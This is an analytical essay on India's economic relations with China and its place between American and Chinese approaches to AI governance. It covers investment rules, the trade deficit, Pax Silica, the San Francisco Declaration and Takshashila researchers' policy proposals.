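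India also limited its own access to Chinese talent, a part of the problem that New Delhi can fix. In 2025 Indian manufacturers, including shoemakers, complained that they had installed Chinese machinery but couldn't start their plants because the technicians had no Indian visas.

The last reason is India's access to American and allied markets. Kewalramani expects New Delhi to avoid Chinese investments that could endanger it. India has signed a series of trade agreements with US allies since 2022 and was still negotiating one with Washington in late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *India's Exports to China Rise 36% as Goyal Seeks Wider Market Access* (2026). This access matters because India exported $87.3 billion of goods to the United States in the year to March 2026 and only $19.5 billion to China, as Malik (2026) reported in *China surpasses US as India's largest trading partner,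 trade deficit widens*.

This concern probably matters less for a plant that supplies Indian buyers, such as one making transformers for the power grid, than for a plant that makes phones for export.

### How Chinese factories could widen the trade deficit

Kewalramani thinks Chinese factories in India would more likely increase India's trade deficit with China at first than shrink it by replacing imports. The deficit was $99.2 billion in the year to March 2025. Chinese investors in India, as in Southeast Asia and Africa, have tended to move only final assembly and keep making materials and components in China.

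Suppose a Chinese company opens a phone plant in India, and each phone sells for $200 and contains $150 of Chinese parts. (The numbers are invented.)

1. The company equips the plant with machines from China, which adds to the deficit before it has made a single phone.
2. If an Indian buys one of its phones instead of a phone imported from China, India imports $150 of parts instead of a $200 phone, and the deficit falls by $50.
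3. If the company sells the phone to an American, India imports $150 of parts that it wouldn't otherwise have needed. The deficit with China grows by $150, although India's trade balance with the whole world improves by $50.
4. The deficit with China falls substantially only when suppliers in India start making the parts.

The deficit therefore widens if the plant mostly adds exports, and may shrink if it mostly replaces finished imports. Recent figures look more like the export case, even though there has been little Chinese investment. Business Standard's *India's trade deficit with China likely to hit $150 billion in FY27* (2026) reports that the deficit rose to $112 billion in the year to March 2026 and could reach $150 billion the following year. It attributes part of the rise to smartphone exporters buying Chinese components. Between April and October 2026, India's exports to China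 grew by 38% and its imports by 31%. But India imports about seven times as much from China as it sells there, so its exports would have to grow about seven times as fast as its imports to keep the deficit from rising.

The Business Standard editorial *India must turn China trade dependence into domestic value addition* (2026) argues that some of the wider trade deficit with China is justified if suppliers are emerging in India at sufficient scale. It also attributes the deficit partly to China's economic model, which favours production over household consumption and which Indian investment rules can do little to change.

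Kewalramani likewise says a real correction would require a long effort to attract suppliers and build local alternatives. The 60-day promise fits this aim well, since it covers components and the machines that make them. But those are also the parts of the supply chain that Beijing has most reason to keep in China.

### Does a Chinese stake in India give India leverage?

In their 2019 paper on 5G, Kewalramani and Kanisetti argued that India gains political leverage over Beijing as Chinese companies acquire a larger stake in the Indian market. They reasoned that companies with a lot of money in India would lobby at home for good relations, and that India could use its control over their investments to pursue political aims.

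China already had a large investment stake in India. Brookings' *Following the Money* (2019) reports that Ananth Krishnan, speaking at a July 2019 event, described a surge of Chinese investment since 2014 and said official figures grossly underestimated it. Less than a year later, Chinese troops crossed the disputed border at several points. The investments didn't prevent this crisis, the worst in decades, but we can't know whether Beijing would have gone further without them.

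The lobbying mechanism is also hard to reconcile with the paper's case against Huawei. If the Party-state can override a company's commercial interests, it can also ignore the company's wish for calm on the Indian border.

After the clash, India used its control over Chinese business through the app bans, the telecom rules and the investment rule. These measures hurt, and Kewalramani's 2024 paper describes persistent anger in China over the treatment of Chinese companies. But in October 2024 the standoff was in its fifth year, and each side was keeping 60,000 troops near the border. Economic punishment didn't bring a quick retreat, though it may have contributed to the later thaw, along with military deployments and China's troubles with Washington.

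China's restrictions show that it also has leverage over India. India can close its market to a Chinese phone maker, but China can withhold the magnets and machines that Indian factories need. China's position looks stronger in the short run, because a missing component can stop a production line at once, while losing a market reduces profits gradually. India's market still matters to China, since India's trade deficit with China averages nearly $12 billion a month, roughly a tenth of China's trade surplus with the world.

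The 2019 claim still holds only in that India can bargain with Chinese companies over the terms of business. The Chinese phone maker Vivo accepted 49% of a manufacturing venture with India's Dixon Technologies, which holds the other 51%, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt Approves Dixon-Vivo JV For Smartphone Manufacturing In India*. Hsiao (2026), in *India's clearance of the Dixon-Vivo venture marks a cautious opening*, interprets the approval as a signal that Chinese investment can pass scrutiny under Indian majority control. Such bargaining is useful industrial policy, but it gives India little influence over Chinese troops.

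In 2024 Kewalramani still called a greater Chinese stake in the Indian economy "strategically beneficial", but added that India must make sure the stake doesn't increase China's ability to coerce it. By September 2025 he expected Beijing to use both coercion and dialogue to get India to accommodate China's rise, as he told Masih (2025) in *India-China Won't Go Back To What It Was*.

Whether an investment meets his condition depends on what would happen if relations broke down. A plant that Indian engineers can run with parts from several countries stays useful after its Chinese partner leaves, much as a downloaded AI model keeps working. Even 51% Indian ownership wouldn't keep a plant useful if it needed Chinese parts and technicians every month, so ownership rules address only part of the risk.

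### The 2024 proposals

In *Contours of a New Modus Vivendi with China*, Kewalramani suggests how India and China could live with their rivalry. China's economy is more than five times the size of India's, and he thinks India can negotiate better terms only by narrowing the gap in power. That requires growth, which in turn requires openness to foreign capital, talent and technology. He warns against shifting the focus of India's politics from growth towards redistribution or more state control.

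His economic proposals follow a policy of "de-risking rather than decoupling":

- **Trade:** India should find more trading partners but keep buying Chinese intermediate goods that help it export and improve its technology. It should restrict imports to counter Chinese subsidies in emerging technologies and in sectors critical to national security.
- **Investment:** India should welcome Chinese capital and talent that build up its manufacturing. A new review mechanism with clear guidelines, conditions and deadlines should replace case-by-case decisions, with democratic oversight.
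- **Closed and open sectors:** India should close a narrow set of sub-sectors to Chinese entities and let capital enter an approved set automatically.

He also wants exchanges between students, scholars and think tanks, and access to Chinese sources online, because Indians who can't study China are more likely to misjudge it.

The March 2026 change adopts some of this by setting deadlines in selected sectors and defining ownership more clearly. But Kewalramani wanted automatic entry to depend on the sector, and the government made it depend on the investor's share of Chinese ownership. A Chinese manufacturer of harmless goods still needs approval, while a global fund with a small Chinese stake can enter any sector already open to automatic foreign investment. His 2024 proposals would therefore open India further to Chinese manufacturers than the government has.

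### The case for much more Chinese capital

Some Indians think the government is still far too cautious. Majumder (2026), in *India Reopens Door to Chinese FDI*, cites Vietnam to argue that the restrictions may keep out the capital, technology and expertise India needs for high-tech manufacturing. The finance ministry called for openness to Chinese capital in its annual Economic Survey in 2024, but the commerce minister rejected the idea within days. ISAS considered a bolder reform that would let Chinese investors buy stakes of up to 24% in Indian companies without prior government approval, and expected it to bring money to several companies that want to expand.

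The idle shoe machinery is good evidence for the know-how part of this case, because Indian companies had bought the equipment but couldn't use it without Chinese technicians.

The evidence on Chinese investment is weaker. Chinese-linked funds faced few obstacles before 2020 and mostly backed e-commerce. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that scrutiny of such funds was ever the main obstacle to investment in India's advanced technology companies.

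Kewalramani's article suggests a reply to the wider case for lifting India's restrictions on Chinese investment. India could lift them and still get little, because Chinese investors want a treaty and Beijing wants to keep factories in China. He also cites Southeast Asia as a place that got assembly plants while production of the valuable components stayed in China, so Vietnam is a less encouraging model than it looks.

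But this reply shows only that opening up might not be enough. If Chinese component makers are already hesitant, a slow approval process gives them another reason to stay away. India could open up further, starting with visas for technicians, which require neither a treaty nor a Chinese shareholder.

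## India between the American and Chinese approaches to AI governance

India uses AI from the United States and China, and both countries want its support for their ideas about how the world should govern the technology. The two governments published rival plans three days apart in July 2025.

### What Washington and Beijing offer

In America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration promised to cut regulation at home and to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to countries willing to join an American alliance. It also promised to resist Chinese influence in international bodies that discuss AI rules. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in a January 2026 speech at the Hudson Institute that the aim was to make the best technology, secure US supply chains and ensure that "American-led systems are the global default".

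For supply chains, Helberg relies on Pax Silica, a US-led coalition. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, describes a reliable supply chain as indispensable to the members' economic security. India joined in February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Helberg presented membership there as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. Indian media often described the coalition as a semiconductor club, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that the State Department had always said it was more about AI than chips.

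By mid-2026 the Pax Silica coalition included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At its June summit, 35 economies signed a statement on AI that commits them to favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports. Critics call the coalition non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but Bean considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

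China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, and it offers developing countries help with computing infrastructure, training and open-source technology. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation.

This appeals to governments that Washington has mostly left out. Pax Silica includes some developing countries, such as Costa Rica and the Philippines, but most developing countries have no chip factories or large mineral deposits to offer, though each has a vote at the UN. India wants to lead these countries too, and Anushka Saxena of Takshashila wrote in June 2026 that the Global South was becoming "another India-China arena". India's own contribution was the AI Impact Summit. In the Carnegie Endowment's essay collection on the summit, *For People,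 Planet, and Progress*, the editors credit it with making development and the spread of AI to ordinary users legitimate organising principles for talks on AI governance.

Neither plan would limit how capable AI systems may become. The two governments mostly disagree about who should supply the technology and where countries should discuss it.

### Kewalramani on the order China wants

Kewalramani has studied China's ideas about world order more closely than its ideas about AI rules. The Takshashila Institution lists seven articles and interviews by him between December 2025 and July 2026, and, judging by their titles, none is about AI. The points about AI below are therefore inferences from his wider work.

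Kewalramani (2024), in *China as a Rising Norm Entrepreneur*, examines the Global Development, Global Security and Global Civilization Initiatives, which Xi Jinping launched between 2021 and 2023. He argues that Beijing uses them to build its authority in the international system. It wants an international environment that keeps the Communist Party in power and favours China's development and security. He concludes that, in pursuing this, China is pushing the norms of global governance in a fundamentally illiberal direction.

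His June 2026 article in The Hindu, "The world that China desires & is shaping", followed a Chinese white paper on global governance. China presented itself as the defender of the order that the United States had built after 1945 and was now dismantling. It pointed to its early payment of UN dues and its support for restoring the World Trade Organization's appeals body. Vision IAS's *The world that China desires and is shaping* (2026), a summary for civil service candidates, describes the article's main idea as "selective revisionism", in which China keeps the institutions but changes their underlying norms.

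Suppose a UN body reviews how governments treat their citizens. China could keep these reviews from embarrassing anyone, without abolishing the body, by persuading members that each country should be judged by standards suited to its own political system. The Chinese scholars Yan and Sun (2026) describe a similar aim, without Kewalramani's alarm, in *The Desired Global Order from Beijing’s Perspective*. They write that Beijing wants security without military alliances, an open world economy, and a political order that applies varying standards to the legitimacy of different systems of government.

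For AI, this suggests that India should pay more attention to the wording of China's proposals than to where they are negotiated. UN talks benefit India because Washington could exclude it from a smaller group. But a UN text might define responsible AI as whatever each government considers lawful, and a state that used face recognition to track dissidents would then comply. India could accept Chinese-funded training for developing countries and still insist on language about individual rights.

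This has two difficulties. First, India shares part of China's position on sovereignty, since it also defends its right to control its own digital space, as it showed when it banned 59 Chinese apps. Second, a health ministry in a poor country may care more about a subsidised data centre than about a clause on rights, so India would have to offer something useful, such as cheap medical or farming software that works in several languages.

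### Whether managed competition helps India

Kewalramani discussed the US-China rivalry in May 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing. He appeared on a programme with Anil Raman, a retired brigadier who studies the United States at Takshashila, and StratNews Global wrote up their discussion in *US-China 'Managed Competition' Can Ensure Predictability For India*. Kewalramani expects the competition to last. He thought the summit was meant to control escalation and help the two sides learn something about each other's red lines, but he doubted that they had achieved much. He thought the most important thing Trump got was a private tour of Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound. Raman thought Trump had come with a weak bargaining position and got good pictures from the visit.

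StratNews Global concluded that the result was good for India, because managed competition is neither a complete split nor a cold war, and agreed rules would make business more predictable. It did not attribute this conclusion to either guest.

The conclusion is plausible for an Indian company that buys American chips and Chinese components, since a sudden ban on either could stop its work. But India also benefits from the rivalry, because Washington would have less reason to give it good terms if it no longer needed help against Beijing. Raman made a gloomier case three days later in The Print, under the headline "As Washington reopens to China, it's closing the door on India". India probably has the most room to maneuver when the two powers compete seriously but avoid a crisis, though it has little influence over whether they do.

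### What Takshashila's AI researchers advise

Kewalramani's colleagues in Takshashila's High-Tech Geopolitics Programme write about AI policy directly. Their most detailed proposals are in *A Pathway to AI Governance* (June 2024), in which Reddy, Pai and colleagues approach the subject from the standpoint of India's national interest. Most governments were then concerned with ethics and safety. The authors accept those concerns but worry more that a few companies will control the technology.

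They divide the AI supply chain into data, computing, models and applications. Google works at every stage, with its own chip designs, data, cloud, models and products. At the time, OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud and offered them through it. Academics and open-source developers may get each input from a different supplier. A company that can't get one of these inputs will struggle to compete, however good it is at the rest, so the authors want competition at every stage.

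| Stage | What Reddy and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| **Data** | A marketplace in which people own their personal data and decide who uses it; datasets that represent the people a system will serve |
| **Computing** | Lower barriers and no monopolies among cloud providers; domestic cloud capacity where national security is at stake |
| **Models** | A choice of models from proprietary to open-source, with government support for open-source AI |
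| **Applications** | Caution where the stakes are high, and freedom to experiment elsewhere |

They expect AI to bring large benefits to public services. Drawing on the economists Vijay Kelkar and Ajay Shah, they argue that governments struggle most with tasks that involve many transactions, a lot of official discretion, high stakes and some secrecy, such as tax collection. AI can handle much of the volume and reduce the discretion, which would help a state with too few capable officials. They also warn that the same systems could be used for surveillance, as they have been in China, and they prefer AI that helps workers to AI that replaces them.

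A later survey complicates their focus on market power. The Dialogue, an Indian think tank, surveyed 308 people with a stake in Indian AI, who saw shortages of skilled people and poorly standardised data as bigger constraints than market concentration, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026). But the respondents also relied heavily on open-source models, which may be why concentration worried them less. If so, the survey supports the 2024 advice on models, while suggesting that India should spend more on training people and cleaning up data.

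The authors were dismissive of extreme dangers. In a note on "AI hype and doomerism", they described warnings by Silicon Valley figures as hype about speculative existential threats. The competition they prefer also works against safety, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Bharath Reddy, the lead author, was a telecom engineer for 12 years before turning to policy. He has since written about this problem in "Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety", a post listed on his Takshashila Institution page. In February 2026 he and four colleagues, including Arindam Goswami, covered the wider subject in *State of AI Governance, 2025*. In June he described the American and Chinese arms race mindset as outdated. By 25 September he had argued in The Indian Express that the two countries were unlikely to limit the development of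 increasingly capable AI systems.

Helberg's speech supports that forecast, because a government that wants its systems to be the global default has a strong reason not to pause while a rival catches up. An event that frightened both governments could still change their minds, but India can't plan on that.

Takshashila's recent advice emphasises diffusion more. Reddy and Rijesh Panicker published *Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion* on 30 September 2026, according to the Takshashila Institution. Goswami argued in October that India should ask for results instead of counting its AI chips, and that building AI infrastructure is not the same as diffusion.

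Part of the reasoning goes back to DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Pai (2025), in *India Can Play a Role in Shaping How AI Diffuses Through Society*, observed that anyone with above-average computer skills could now hope to run a model close to the best. He expected money to move from building AI to using it much earlier than people had thought. He also argued that public policy can influence how AI spreads, which is encouraging for India because it trains few leading models.

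The Indian government takes a similar view. Ray (2026), in *India's AI playbook*, describes the government's strategy as driven by uses in education, healthcare, energy, farming and finance. Vinay Kwatra, the ambassador in Washington, told a Seattle audience in September that what works there would not work in India, and that a small grocer would pay Rs 300 a month for AI only if it delivered something useful (IANS, 2026).

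The International Monetary Fund ranks India 72nd of 174 countries for AI preparedness, with a score of 0.49, compared with 0.63 for China and 0.77 for the United States, according to Open magazine's *Artificial Intelligence: Capitalising the Future*.

Faster diffusion can also make India more dependent. If a million grocers adopt the same American service, they become more productive, but they would all suffer if that service stopped. A government that wants both diffusion and autonomy has to consider how easily users can switch. It could, for example, require public hospitals to keep their records in a form that another company's model can read.

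### Does strategic autonomy survive?

A more useful test of India's strategic autonomy than total independence is whether it can refuse a foreign government's demand and withstand the consequences. No country makes every part of an AI system by itself, so autonomy has to allow for some dependence.

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 pass this test fairly easily. They are non-binding, rely mostly on existing laws, and put responsible innovation ahead of cautionary restraint, other things being equal. This is close to what Washington wants from other governments, but India has its own reasons for this approach and remains free to legislate later. However, the guidelines give Indian officials little leverage over a foreign company that declines to cooperate. The test would be harder if India wanted a binding rule that the United States opposed.

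India's autonomy is weakest in chips and cloud services. Its AI companies depend heavily on American suppliers of both, and most use of general-purpose language models in India runs on foreign platforms, as Open magazine notes. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, compares this to colonial trade, when India exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. In Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), he said that India now exports data and imports intelligence, and that it must avoid becoming a "digital colony".

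The comparison is too strong in one respect, since India can now set its own trade policy, which it couldn't do under colonial rule. It can also run downloaded open-weight models when a foreign service fails. But joining the American coalition, Pax Silica, has not made India's AI supply secure. India was already a member when Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced model in June.

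On 15 November 2026 India went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The signatories agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technology and critical infrastructure that need protection, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technology includes software, materials and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power grids and communications networks. Five proposed working groups would deal with innovation policy, adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience.

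Formally, India gave up little. Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the declaration doesn't name China or list prohibited suppliers, and that it doesn't give India any investment or automatic access to controlled technology. India had already shut Huawei out of its 5G networks for its own reasons.

The working groups matter more than the text. The signatories want stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence or control", and someone must decide what counts as undue. If each government decides for itself, India can keep Chinese models off its power grid while letting a start-up use them for crop advice. If the groups agree on a shared list of untrusted suppliers, India may have to turn away Chinese component makers just as it is opening its market to them.

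China's Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. This is the strategic risk that Kewalramani and Kanisetti described in 2019. The article itself does not harm India, but China could follow it by slowing exports of magnets or machines.

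India still has a good deal of freedom to choose its rules and partners, but much less freedom to do without American technology. The declaration could deepen this existing dependence if India treats membership as a substitute for backup suppliers, or reduce it if the working groups help India get chips and components from several countries.

### The case for binding safety rules

In January 2026, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, argued instead that India should press for binding safety rules, which neither the United States nor China offers and India's own guidelines don't contain.

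Reddy's forecast makes this position more attractive, because if Washington and Beijing won't restrain themselves, someone else has to ask them to. But it also makes the position less realistic, because they are the two governments most likely to refuse, and a treaty without them would leave out most of the world's leading AI developers.

The disagreement depends largely on where people think the danger comes from. Goswami's August 2026 article in Firstpost is headlined "Govern AI where it can actually hurt you". If the worst harms come from use, such as a bank's model wrongly refusing loans, Indian regulators can deal with them at home without a treaty. But if they come from the development of very capable systems, Indian regulators can't reach them, because India's guidelines don't govern training runs in California or Hangzhou. An accident there could affect Indians as much as anyone.

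Pressing for binding rules could also annoy Washington, which supplies the chips and has asked its partners to avoid strict regulation. India has some leverage because AI companies want its users. It could start with rules for anyone selling advanced AI in India, such as a duty to report serious incidents, and then ask other large markets to adopt them. These rules would fall well short of a treaty, but companies would have to obey them even if their own governments had signed nothing.
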